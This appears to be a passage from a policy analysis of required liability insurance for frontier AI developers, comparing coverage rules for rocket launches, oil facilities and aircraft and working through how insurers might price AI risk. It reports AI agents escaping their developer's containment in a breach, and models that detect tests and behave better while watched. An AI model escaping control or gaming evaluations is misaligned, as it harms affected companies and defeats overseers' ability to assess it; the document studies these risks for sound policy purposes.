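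The customers whose datasets the agents accessed might sue too, but they would have to show that the access caused them a loss. A liability policy is meant to cover any damages or settlements that OpenAI owed to Hugging Face or these customers. The agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, but a liability policy would not cover that damage.

California's suit, filed on November 16, accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, a $2,500 penalty from each defendant for every proven violation, the return of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the alleged violations. Liability policies generally cover compensation to injured people, not penalties or surrendered profits. An insurer might pay for OpenAI's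 lawyers, but the required insurance probably wouldn't cover most of what California is seeking.

The insured loss from the breach may therefore be small, even though hundreds of agents escaped their developer's control. An insurer could still raise OpenAI's premium, because the breach is evidence that OpenAI's containment was poor and that the next escape might cost more. But it would do so only if it expected courts to make OpenAI pay for that escape. Weil's punitive damages for near misses would make events like this one more expensive in themselves.

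### American law and proposals in late 2026

The Trump administration says it wants to rely heavily on liability to make AI safe. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that he and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But Eastland found few precedents on who must pay for harm by rogue agents, or on how careful developers have to be. Stanciuc reports that Weil told Bloomberg an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible. An insurer writing policies under this law would have to guess how courts will rule as well as how models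 will behave.

Courts have begun to clarify some of the law. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case over a teenager's suicide, a court ruled that a chatbot app could be a product and let a claim over its design go ahead (UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*). Product liability gives victims another way to sue besides ordinary negligence, though they still have to prove a defect. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT, with claims that include negligence and strict liability (PPC Land (2026)). Unlike California, Florida is also asking for damages.

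Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argued in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that judges and state legislators lack the tools to apply liability consistently or fairly. Weil replied that the basic principles of negligence hardly vary from state to state. He added that strict liability creates no patchwork of requirements because it gives companies nothing to comply with.

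Proposals in Congress differ on whether developers should face negligence or strict liability. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. This is close to a negligence rule, although their bill also covers the operators of agents and adds criminal liability (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, released as a discussion draft on October 7, would make developers responsible for harm by their agents even if they had taken reasonable care. Trahan's draft would give insurers much more reason than the Hawley-Murphy bill to demand precautions beyond the industry's usual practice.

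Other proposals would reduce liability. The RISE Act, a Senate bill, would protect a developer from lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals use its products to serve clients, as long as the developer publishes certain information and has not been reckless (Congress.wiki). For those uses, an insurer would care about the developer's disclosures and any recklessness, but not about ordinary errors.

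Federal law could also displace the state tort law that most claims depend on. In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). How much liability remained would depend on whether the override covered ordinary tort suits. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, are preparing their own bills on testing, consumer protection and company liability (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*). If Congress required insurance but overrode state tort law without a liability rule to replace it, developers would have to buy policies that almost never paid out.

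## How would a regulator set the required amount?

Even with clear liability rules, a government that requires insurance has to decide how much. Weil's July 2026 essay gives no figure or formula.

Governments already set amounts like this for other dangerous activities. For rocket launches, US officials base the amount on estimates of how much damage an accident could do and how likely it is. For offshore oil facilities, the United States uses a table based on the size of the worst possible spill. The European Union uses a table for aircraft, based on their weight.

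### The rule for rocket launches

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial space launches in the United States. Its licence review has five parts, including a safety review and proof that the company can pay for an accident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025).

The amount depends on the launch's maximum probable loss. eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, the government's online text of the rule, defines this as the greatest loss from injury or property damage that is "reasonably expected" to result. A loss from harm to outsiders counts as reasonably expected if its probability is at least one in ten million. For harm to government property and to government staff involved in the launch, the threshold is one in 100,000.

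The company starts by sending the FAA a detailed description of the flight. eCFR's *Information Requirements for Obtaining a Maximum Probable Loss Determination* requires this to include the trajectory, the rocket's stages and propellants, the payload, and the number of people near hazardous work on the ground. The company must also describe the ways the launch could fail, give a probability for each, and estimate how many fragments the rocket would break into. The FAA has 90 days to set the figure after it receives all the information.

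The FAA then simulates thousands of accidents, covering every foreseeable failure at each stage of the flight. As the FAA explained in a report to Congress, a computer model predicts where each fragment would land and how many people it would kill or seriously injure. The combined results give the probability of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on. The FAA counts each casualty as $3 million, so the loss from casualties is

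$3 million × n

where n is the largest number for which the probability of n or more casualties is at least one in ten million. It estimates property damage from a similar curve.

Suppose a simulation gives a one in a million chance of 10 or more casualties, a one in ten million chance of 30 or more, and a one in 100 million chance of 80 or more. The FAA would count 30 casualties, or $90 million, and add any property damage. An accident with 80 casualties could still happen, but it would not affect the requirement. The FAA stresses in its guidance page *Financial Responsibility* that the maximum probable loss is not the maximum possible loss.

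The FAA also caps the required coverage for harm to outsiders at $500 million or the most the world insurance market sells at a reasonable cost, whichever is less. The cap for government property is $100 million. Requirements are often around $100 million, according to the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), the report of an advisory committee made up largely of launch companies, trade groups, insurers and brokers.

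If claims exceed the required insurance, the federal government may pay the next layer, which the law sets at $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017), from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), put this layer at about $3.1 billion. The company or whoever else is legally liable must pay anything beyond that. Under eCFR's *United States payment of excess third-party liability claims*, the government pays its share only to the extent that Congress provides for it by law. Congress has no obligation to do so, according to a law firm's blog post, Ground Based Space Matters' *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry “Indemnification”* (2018).

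A launch company can set aside its own money instead of buying a policy. If it buys one, the insurer must pay victims even if the company has broken the policy's conditions or stopped paying the premium. An AI rule would need a similar term. Otherwise an insurer could require safety tests and then refuse to pay victims because the developer had skipped them.

### Where the threshold came from

In 1996 the FAA reasoned that safety rules at federal launch sites already kept the chance of a casualty among the public to about one in a million. If it had used that as the threshold, the maximum probable loss would have been zero and nobody would have had to insure. The FAA doubted that Congress had intended this, so it set the threshold at one in ten million. It did not base that figure on an estimate of how much coverage victims would need.

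The FAA committee cited this history in 2024 when it recommended raising the threshold to one in a million, which would reduce the insurance that its launch-company members have to buy. The FAA told the committee that, on general assumptions, the newer simulations were unlikely to give negligible amounts at that threshold. The committee also pointed out that about 1,000 US launches since 1986 had not injured any member of the public. But from 1,000 launches without an injury, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of one is below roughly 1 in 330 per launch. That record is far too short to establish whether the chance of a major accident is one in a million or one in ten million. Frontier AI has an even shorter record, so an AI regulator couldn't choose a threshold from experience either.

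Auditors have found errors in the FAA's method, some of which raised the requirement and some of which lowered it. Until the mid-2010s the FAA estimated the area where debris could injure people, multiplied it by the population density, and increased the result by 50% near the launch site to account for fires and collapsing buildings. It then valued each casualty at $3 million and added 50% to the total for property damage. In 2017 GAO reported that this method had probably overstated the number of casualties, but that the $3 million figure, unchanged since 1988, was probably too low.

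The FAA replaced the casualty estimates with simulations but kept the $3 million figure. A study it commissioned suggested roughly doubling that figure. The committee wanted to keep $3 million, partly because a higher figure would raise insurance costs almost in proportion. The FAA estimates that casualties determine about 80 percent of the requirements for the flight itself.

A second audit, GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018), found that the FAA had changed its method without checking whether the thresholds still made sense. The FAA therefore couldn't tell whether companies were buying too much insurance or the government was carrying too much risk. GAO's recommendation to re-examine the thresholds was still open in 2026, although in May the FAA settled which simulation software to use.

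The one in ten million threshold and the $500 million cap were both still in force as of August 2026. The government layer was due to expire in September 2025, but SpaceNews reported that the final text of a defence bill extended it to September 2028. The U.S. Code's *51 U.S.C. · Chapter 509* shows that Congress enacted the bill, which also moved the expiry date for covering space flight participants under a launch company's policy from 2025 to 2028. The online regulation still has the old date for those participants.

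### Simpler rules for oil and aircraft

The owner or operator of an offshore oil facility in the United States must show that it could pay for a spill. It estimates the worst possible spill and looks up the required amount in a table. For a production platform, the estimate is the sum of the oil in its tanks and flow lines, the oil that would leak from a broken pipeline, and a day's flow from a blowout of its largest well (BOEM, the federal Bureau of Ocean Energy Management). For a well, the estimate is four times the estimated uncontrolled flow in the first 24 hours (FindLaw's copy of the rule).

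The amounts come from BOEM's *Coverage Requirements For Worst Case Oil Spill Discharge Volumes*. They are higher for small facilities on the outer continental shelf, the federally controlled seabed generally beyond state waters.

| Worst-case spill (barrels) | On the outer continental shelf | Elsewhere offshore |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000, up to 10,000 | $35 million | $10 million |
| Over 10,000, up to 35,000 | $35 million | $35 million |
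| Over 35,000, up to 70,000 | $70 million | $70 million |
| Over 70,000, up to 105,000 | $105 million | $105 million |
| Over 105,000 | $150 million | $150 million |

At the top of most of these bands, the requirement is $1,000 a barrel. It stops rising at $150 million, so a facility that could spill a million barrels needs only $150 of coverage per barrel. A company with several facilities has to show only the highest amount required for any one of them, according to CustomsMobile's *How much OSFR must I demonstrate?*. That is reasonable if two facilities are unlikely to have major spills at once, but it would be less reasonable for AI, because many copies of one model can have the same flaw and fail together.

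The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 785/2004* (2004) sets the minimum insurance that aircraft operators must carry for harm to people and property outside the aircraft. An aircraft can't take off until its operator has shown proof of insurance. The amounts are in special drawing rights (SDRs), an International Monetary Fund accounting unit worth somewhat more than a dollar.

| Maximum take-off weight | Minimum coverage per accident |
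|---|---|
| Under 500 kg | 0.75 million SDRs |
| Under 1,000 kg | 1.5 million SDRs |
| Under 2,700 kg | 3 million SDRs |
| Under 6,000 kg | 7 million SDRs |
| Under 12,000 kg | 18 million SDRs |
| Under 25,000 kg | 80 million SDRs |
| Under 50,000 kg | 150 million SDRs |
| Under 200,000 kg | 300 million SDRs |
| Under 500,000 kg | 500 million SDRs |
| 500,000 kg or more | 700 million SDRs |

The European Commission explained in 2008 that weight reflects the damage each type of aircraft could do to third parties, according to a text published by EU Monitor. Weight doesn't indicate how likely a crash is, so a well-maintained aircraft and a neglected one of the same weight need the same coverage, and insurers are left to charge the neglected one more. Weil wants a similar division of work for AI. Under the launch rule, by contrast, the probability of an accident affects the amount of coverage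 as well as the price.

### Applying the launch method to AI

Suppose a regulator identifies four ways a developer's systems could cause serious harm over a year. The figures are invented, but the largest loss is plausible, since Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

| Scenario | Loss | Chance in a year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents damage several companies' systems | $200 million | 1 in 100 | $2 million |
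| A cyberattack stops payments across a region | $5 billion | 1 in 2,000 | $2.5 million |
| An attack disables much of a national power grid | $100 billion | 1 in 50,000 | $2 million |
| A criminal uses a model to start a pandemic | $10 trillion | 1 in 5 million | $2 million |

The maximum probable loss is the largest loss whose probability is at or above the threshold. At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the regulator would count the payments attack and ignore the two rarer scenarios, so the developer would need $5 billion of coverage. At the launch rule's threshold of 1 in 10 million, the developer would need $10 trillion.

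| Yearly threshold | Required coverage |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $200 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $100 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | $10 trillion |

Each scenario adds about the same amount to the expected yearly loss, so a regulator can't use expected loss to choose between thresholds. The choice of threshold determines how much harm the insurance should cover and how much to leave to the developer's own assets, the government or the victims.

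The launch threshold applies to each launch, whereas these AI thresholds apply to a whole year. The Congressional Research Service counted 113 licensed launches and reentries in fiscal year 2023. If each had exactly a 1 in 10 million chance of causing losses above its maximum probable loss, the chance that at least one would do so that year was about 1 in 88,000. A yearly threshold of 1 in 100,000 would therefore match the launch industry's standard more closely than 1 in 10 million. In the invented case, the required amount at that threshold would be $100 billion.

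Small errors in the probabilities could also greatly change the required amount. If the chance of the grid attack were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 50,000, the requirement at the 1 in 10,000 threshold would jump from $5 billion to $100 billion. A fuller list of scenarios would make the jumps smaller, but the amount would still depend on probabilities that nobody can measure well. The FAA can estimate launch risks from the physics of falling debris, maps of where people live and the behaviour of failing rockets. The chance that someone uses a model to start a pandemic depends on who wants to do it, what else they need and how well public health defences work.

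The regulator would also have to decide what counts as a loss and what value to place on each death. The launch definition covers only injury and property damage, but an AI-run fraud might cause purely financial losses. A disaster that killed a million people would cost $3 trillion at the FAA's figure of $3 million per death, but $9.6 trillion at the $9.6 million that the US Department of Transportation used in 2016 to value safety measures. The FAA considers the higher figure unsuitable for launches because it reflects what people would pay to be safer, while launch insurance covers what victims could claim. Required AI insurance would also pay only what victims could claim, so its scenarios should use likely damages awards.

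### Could a simple measure work for AI?

A regulator could avoid estimating these probabilities by tying the required amount to a measurable feature of an AI system, as aviation rules tie it to an aircraft's weight. In his July essay, Weil lists training compute, capability and safety evaluations, and the scope of deployment as measures insurers could use to set premiums. A regulator could use these measures, and whether a model's weights have been released, to set the required amount, but they would have to indicate how much harm a system could do.

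Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is a poor basis for the required amount. Like an aircraft's take-off weight, it is a single number that can be estimated in advance, so a regulator could use it to set the amount before training begins. But an aircraft of a given weight can do roughly the same damage as it could in 2004, and the Irish Aviation Authority's *Insurance Requirements for Air Carriers and Aircraft Operators* still lists the EU's amounts from that year for third-party harm, even after two amendments to the regulation. AI developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute, so a fixed table would require less and less coverage for equally dangerous models. Compute also leaves out what happens after training, such as giving a model new tools. It might still help a regulator decide which companies must insure, if officials updated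 the cut-off often.

Tests of a model's capabilities relate more directly to possible harm. A regulator could require more coverage if a model can break into well-defended networks or guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. But a developer would then have a reason to avoid finding these abilities, so an independent party would have to run the tests. The regulator would also have to convert the results into a dollar amount, and a test showing that a model can attack a simulated network doesn't show whether real attacks would cost $1 billion or $50 billion. Tests of safeguards are more useful for setting the premium than the required amount, since most safeguards make harm less likely without changing how bad it could be.

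The scale of a model's deployment is similar to the number of people beneath a rocket's path. A regulator could count the model's users, the agents running at once, or the banks and power companies that give those agents access to their systems. Developers already have most of these figures. The measure would have to include the developer's own use as well as its customers', because the Hugging Face breach came from agents that OpenAI was testing internally.

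A regulator can easily verify that a model's weights have been published, but the danger from publishing them has no natural end date. By contrast, insurance for an orbital launch can end 30 days after the rocket's ignition or the payload's separation, whichever is later, because most of the danger has passed by then. Publishing a weak model does little harm, so a regulator would also have to consider the model's capabilities.

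A workable table would probably combine several measures. For example, it might require $1 billion of coverage from any developer above a certain level of compute, and $5 billion if independent testers find one of several listed capabilities, such as advanced hacking. It might double the amount for a developer that publishes the weights or runs more than a million agents at once. Under this invented table, publishing the weights of a model with advanced hacking abilities would require $10 billion of coverage.

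Companies would try to stay just below each threshold. An oil company that lowers its worst-case estimate from 106,000 to 104,000 barrels reduces its requirement by $45 million, and an AI developer could gain far more by keeping a test score just under a threshold. Officials would have to watch for this and revise the table as models changed.

### Can officials set the amount without judging safety?

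Whether Weil is right that officials could set the minimum without judging which models are safe depends on how they set it.

An AI regulator that copied the FAA's method for rocket launches would have to judge how likely each failure is. The FAA has to do this because a rocket that is more likely to fail over a city can have a higher maximum probable loss. It began researching its current method in 2003 and, with help from outside contractors, finished preparing it for routine use in January 2016. The FAA committee understands that only a small group within the agency can run the software and analyse the results, even now. The FAA could limit the extra work because its safety reviews already supplied much of the analysis. An AI regulator that used insurance to replace safety approval would have no such reviews to draw on.

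The claim is closer to the truth if the regulator sets amounts from a table. Officials would judge how much damage a kind of system could do, and leave insurers to judge how likely a particular developer is to cause it. Officials wouldn't have to declare any model safe or unsafe, but they would need experts to choose the measures and amounts, and to notice when a new capability made the table out of date.

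Requiring as much coverage as insurers can sell is the option that needs the least knowledge of AI, and it would set the required amount in much of the invented case. If insurers could provide at most $20 billion for one company, as Trout estimated, a launch-style cap would reduce any threshold result of $100 billion or more to $20 billion.

But a cap based on reasonable cost would conflict with Weil's purpose. The launch committee proposed treating insurance as unreasonably expensive if its price would stop a company from competing in the world launch market. That suits a law that Congress passed partly to promote the launch industry. Weil thinks the system is working if a developer can't afford the premium and has to slow down. Under the cap, the required amount could fall when insurers became more worried and raised their prices. To prevent that, officials would have to work out whether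 high prices came from a shortage of insurers' capital or from the danger the developer posed, which would require them to judge safety themselves.

Insurers may also refuse to cover certain harms at any price. The launch committee noted that space policies exclude damage from nuclear materials, and asked the government to cover such claims from the first dollar. If AI insurers similarly excluded biological weapons, a requirement based on the coverage they sell would leave harm from those weapons uncovered, even if the required total were $20 billion.

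Officials could avoid most of these problems by requiring the same amount from every frontier developer, based on what insurers can provide to the whole industry, and refusing to lower it for a company that gets expensive quotes. They would still have to list the harms that a policy must cover. Weil's claim is largely right for this version, in which only the premium would reflect differences between developers. But he wants the minimum to vary with the circumstances, which would require officials to know which circumstances make AI more dangerous.

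## How would an insurer price a frontier model?

Suppose a frontier developer wants liability insurance with a limit of $300 million. An insurer could start from the four invented scenarios in the previous section. For each one, it would multiply the chance of the accident by what it would have to pay, which can't exceed the limit. The table shows this calculation for limits of $300 million and $20 billion.

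| Scenario and total harm | Chance in a year | Expected payout, $300 million limit | Expected payout, $20 billion limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents damage several companies' systems ($200 million) | 1 in 100 | $2 million | $2 million |
| A cyberattack stops payments across a region ($5 billion) | 1 in 2,000 | $150,000 | $2.5 million |
| An attack disables much of a national power grid ($100 billion) | 1 in 50,000 | $6,000 | $400,000 |
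| A criminal uses a model to start a pandemic ($10 trillion) | 1 in 5 million | $60 | $4,000 |
| Total | | About $2.2 million | About $4.9 million |

The smaller policy would cost much more than its expected loss, which is about 0.7 percent of its limit. After talking to insurers, Trout thought a few of them might cover a developer's catastrophic risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of about 6 to 10 percent of the limit. A $300 million policy would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year.

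His figures for more familiar policies are far lower. Cyber insurance, which covers hacking and data breaches, typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit. Technology companies typically pay 0.3 to 3 percent for policies that cover errors in their products and services.

### Why is the premium so far above the expected loss?

Premiums have to cover more than claims. Insurers usually aim to pay out 40 to 60 percent of their premiums in claims, according to Trout, so an expected loss of $2.2 million would lead to a premium of roughly $3.6 million to $5.4 million. The costs of capital and ambiguity could explain most of the remaining gap.

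An insurer has to keep capital available for claims that may never come, and its investors expect a return on that money. A car insurer spreads its risk over millions of drivers, so it needs little capital for each one. An insurer with only a few AI developers as customers could face a single claim larger than many years of premiums. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include Weil and several insurers, explains that rare, severe losses make an insurer hold more capital for the same expected loss. In the worst case, each new policy adds risk faster than it adds premiums.

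The charge for ambiguity covers an insurer's doubt about its own estimates. Suppose experts' estimates of the yearly chance of the $200 million accident range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20. A cautious insurer might use the higher figure, which would raise the expected payout for that accident from $2 million to $10 million. Suppose also that the insurer spends $3 million on brokers, testing and lawyers, and holds $200 million of capital, on which investors want 5 percentage points more than safe bonds pay.

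| Part of the premium | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected loss | $2.2 million |
| Expenses | $3 million |
| Cost of capital | $10 million |
| Charge for ambiguity | $8 million |
| Total | $23.2 million |

The total is 7.7 percent of the limit, within the range Trout reported. But this breakdown is invented, and insurers may instead think accidents are more likely than the scenarios assume. If they quoted 6 to 10 percent and aimed for their usual payout ratio, they would expect yearly claims of 2.4 to 6 percent of the limit, several times the 0.7 percent in the example.

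In this breakdown, a developer gains more by showing the insurer how safe it already is than by becoming safer. Convincing the insurer that the chance of the $200 million accident is 1 in 100, which is the true figure, would save $8 million. Halving that chance would reduce the true expected loss by $1 million. Weil calls the ambiguity surcharge a "tax on opacity and misalignment" and expects it to encourage better evaluations, monitoring and containment, but it can do so only where a developer can remove the insurer's doubt. If nobody knows how to measure a risk, careful and careless developers will pay the same surcharge.

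These sums are also small for a leading developer. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $30 million in revenue about every four hours. If the coverage limit were $300 million, the policy's conditions would probably influence such a company more than the price would.

A $20 billion policy would cost enough to matter, mostly because of the capital the insurer would hold behind it. If the insurer again held capital equal to two-thirds of the limit and paid the same 5 percent a year for it, that capital would cost about $670 million annually. The expected loss would be $4.9 million, only a little over twice that of the smaller policy.

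Weil concedes that extreme risks would hardly affect the premium. In the table, eliminating the pandemic risk would save society an expected $2 million a year, but it would save the insurer only $4,000 on the larger policy and $60 on the smaller one. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

Extreme risks could still affect the price through the cost of capital. If a developer's evidence persuaded the insurer and its regulators that a total loss was less likely, the insurer might hold $10 billion in capital against the larger policy instead of $13.3 billion. That would save about $170 million a year, far more than any change in the expected loss would save.

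### What evidence could change the price?

An insurer learns little from a clean record. If it thinks the two estimates for the $200 million accident, 1 in 100 and 1 in 20, are equally likely, it expects to pay $6 million a year for such accidents. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a year without an accident lowers that figure only to $5.9 million, and ten such years lower it to $5.2 million. An accident in the first year would instead raise it from $6 million to $8.7 million.

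An insurer can learn more from one good test than from ten years without a claim. Suppose testers check whether AI agents can escape from the developer's test environment. A developer with the lower risk would pass 90 percent of the time, and one with the higher risk would pass 30 percent of the time. The insurer would lower its estimate of the expected payout to $4 million if the developer passed and raise it to $9 million if the developer failed.

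Trout and colleagues want insurers to rely on several kinds of test while claims data is scarce. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, let an insurer compare models and sort applicants, but they are too general for pricing a particular system. Performance evaluations imitate the conditions in which a system will work and estimate how often it fails. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave, which helps the insurer gauge how costly a failure could be. For example, they might find the most sensitive data they can get an agent to leak. For groups of agents, testers can corrupt one agent's output and see whether the error spreads.

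Tests of dangerous capabilities matter more at high policy limits. Suppose tests show that a new model can break into well-defended networks, and the insurer raises its estimate of the chance of the payments attack from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200. The expected loss rises by about $1.4 million on a $300 million policy and by $22.5 million on a $5 billion policy.

Insurers can use safeguard tests to distinguish between developers whose models are equally capable. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' frontier models. The results varied dramatically, apparently because the safeguards differed. The report also recommends that prices reflect how robust the safeguards are. Some defences keep an agent's commands separate from the data it reads, so that instructions hidden in a web page can't take control of it. Others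 only try to recognise suspicious text, and a creative attacker may get past them.

As precedents, the report cites nuclear insurers, whose premiums have differed by up to about 40 percent depending on engineers' findings, and cyber insurers, who give discounts of up to 25 percent for excellent security. A 40 percent discount on the hypothetical $23.2 million premium would be $9.3 million, nearly all of the $10.2 million charged for expected loss and ambiguity. An AI insurer could afford that discount only if the evidence removed almost all of its doubt or allowed it to hold less capital.

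Other evidence would mainly affect the policy's conditions. If a security audit found that too many employees could copy a model's weights, the insurer could set a deadline for restricting access. Records of incidents and near misses can show whether a developer notices its failures and fixes them. But raising the premium for every reported near miss would discourage developers from recording them.

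A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An insurer could turn the assumptions the argument depends on into conditions of the policy. If the developer's argument relies on staff reviewing every risky action by an agent, the policy could require that review and the logs to prove it.

### Risk models and standards in use today

Trout and colleagues propose a formula for pricing AI agents:

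premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is what an incident costs, probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The next two factors adjust for the system's design and safeguards and for the industry that uses it. Accumulation is the risk that a single flaw will lead to claims from many policyholders at once.

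Suppose incidents cost $20,000 on average and happen once in a million tasks, and a company's agents carry out 50 million tasks a year. The expected loss is $1 million a year. The insurer might multiply this by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.25 for a risky industry and 1.5 for accumulation, which gives $1.5 million. If the insurer's margin is 25 percent of the premium, the premium is $2 million.

The formula suits a business that runs customer service agents, because small failures are common enough to count. Testing can't measure the chance of a frontier developer's worst accidents this way. A million test runs without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million. That would still allow up to about 150 failures a year over 50 million tasks.

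The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, has tried to measure how the overall rate of AI incidents is changing. It built one index of incidents, from sources such as public databases, company disclosures and lawsuits, and another of AI use. Trout and colleagues report that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over that period. They warn that the data is noisy and that the indices combine very different kinds of event. Even if the trend is real, an insurer charging a fixed premium would have seen its customers' incidents double each year, so they recommend basing premiums on use. They also find that the worst incidents are becoming more costly.

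AIUC first released AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents, in 2025. An agent must reach set scores in standard tests, which are repeated every quarter, and AIUC also revises the standard quarterly. Trout and colleagues compare this to checking how quickly a car stops, instead of whether it has brakes. For invented answers, for example, AIUC-1 requires particular safeguards and makes certification depend on passing outside tests. The international standard ISO 42001 doesn't mention the problem. The US government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework names it and recommends safeguards but sets no passing score. Trout and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, as several of them work for AIUC.

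Before certifying an agent, AIUC helps the company fix any gaps, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. It then tests the agent for failures such as data leaks and unsafe actions. A full audit follows, done by firms including the British standards body BSI, which checks a company's policies and controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, joined AIUC in offering a certification of business risks from AI, Bramwell reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026).

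The company seeking AIUC-1 certification chooses its own auditor, an arrangement Weil criticises in independent verification organisations. AIUC carries out the technical tests itself, so the company can't choose who runs them. An insurer cares most about whether certified agents cause fewer losses, but the standard is too new to have much of a claims record.

AIUC-1 also has no controls for the developers of frontier models, which are the companies that required insurance is meant to cover. It applies to businesses that build or use agents. An equivalent standard for model developers would have to cover things like the security of model weights, tests for dangerous capabilities and the containment of models during training and testing.

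Insurers also lack catastrophe models for AI. For hurricanes, they use physics to simulate storms that have not happened and the damage those storms would cause. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist acknowledge that sophisticated risk modelling for frontier AI is critical and still missing, although AIUC and a few others are working on it. Trout and colleagues call on modelling firms to develop AI disaster scenarios with estimates of the losses to expect once in 100 or 250 years. Until such models exist, an insurer can test a developer's systems in some detail but has to use judgment to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

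### Conditions, monitoring and new assessments

An insurer that can't calculate an accurate price can still refuse to cover a developer that omits an obvious precaution. Trout gives the example of cyber insurers that require customers to use multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. An AI insurer could similarly require developers to protect against hidden instructions in the material that agents read. The insurer only needs to know that the precaution is worth its cost, not the exact chance of an accident.

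Trout and colleagues suggest auditing each policyholder in two rounds. After the first, the insurer helps the company fix any problems. If the company hasn't fixed them by the second, it pays more or loses its coverage at renewal. Technical tests would happen about once a quarter, and a full audit once a year.

Between tests, the insurer could monitor how a system is used. When the policyholder is a business that rents a model, the report proposes getting data from the model's developer, such as which tools an agent uses, how often it takes high-impact actions and how often filters block a request. This wouldn't work as well when the developer is the policyholder, because the insurer would depend on data from the company it was monitoring. The insurer would need direct access to the logs, or an outside firm with that access.

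Through monitoring, the insurer would also learn when its original price no longer fits. Weil would require a new assessment for a new frontier training run, a release of weights, or a model that shows capabilities beyond those already evaluated. For ordinary growth in use, he points to workers' compensation insurance, which covers injuries at work. The employer pays a premium based on expected payroll, and the insurer adjusts it at the end of the year to reflect actual payroll. An AI developer could likewise pay a premium based on the expected number of agent tasks and settle the difference later.

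Containment failures should probably lead to a new assessment too, even if they cause little damage. After the Hugging Face breach, an insurer would have wanted to know whether OpenAI's other test environments had the same weakness before continuing to cover the company on the old terms.

If the law required insurers to pay victims even when a developer had broken the policy's conditions, as the rocket launch rules do, an insurer couldn't enforce those conditions by refusing claims. It could instead raise the premium, refuse to renew, or pay the victims and then recover the money from the developer. But it could recover little from a developer bankrupted by a disaster, so it would have a strong reason to check compliance beforehand.

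### Can insurers know enough?

Critics of the proposal doubt that anyone can price a catastrophe that has never happened. Weil replies that an insurer doesn't need to know the exact probability, only a price at which it is willing to take the risk. Insurers covered satellites before there was any record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down.

Trout adds evidence that insurers can do this well. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear insurance premiums that insurers were assuming one serious accident in about 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000 years. A 1992 analysis of actual incidents found that the insurers' figure was closer to the truth. However, premiums normally include charges for capital and ambiguity as well as expected losses, so the insurers' success may owe as much to caution as to knowledge.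 Reading the AI quotes in the same way would imply that insurers expect a total loss every 10 to 17 years.

Trout's other cases suggest that insurers price a risk fairly well once they have recognised it, even with little data, and badly when they haven't thought of it. Life insurers plan for epidemics, and they came through COVID-19 fairly well. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Before September 11, 2001, American commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra cost. Afterwards, Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of coverage.

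AI involves both kinds of risk. Insurers already know about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. They know much less about failures in which large groups of agents act together, such as the Hugging Face breach, which involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents. Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than 50 people worldwide study such failures full-time.

Even a recognised risk is hard to price if the tests are misleading. Some models can detect when they are being tested and behave better. In the containment example, suppose a risky developer's agents detected the test and stayed where they were. That developer would pass as often as a safe one, so a pass would leave the expected payout at $6 million instead of reducing it to $4 million. An insurer could disguise its tests as ordinary work or rely more on records of real use. It might also examine a model's internal processing,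 but Trout and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how reliable those methods are, and that the methods require access developers may be reluctant to give. Weil's ambiguity charge would partly help, because an insurer that suspected its tests were misleading would charge more, but the insurer still wouldn't know which developers were dangerous.

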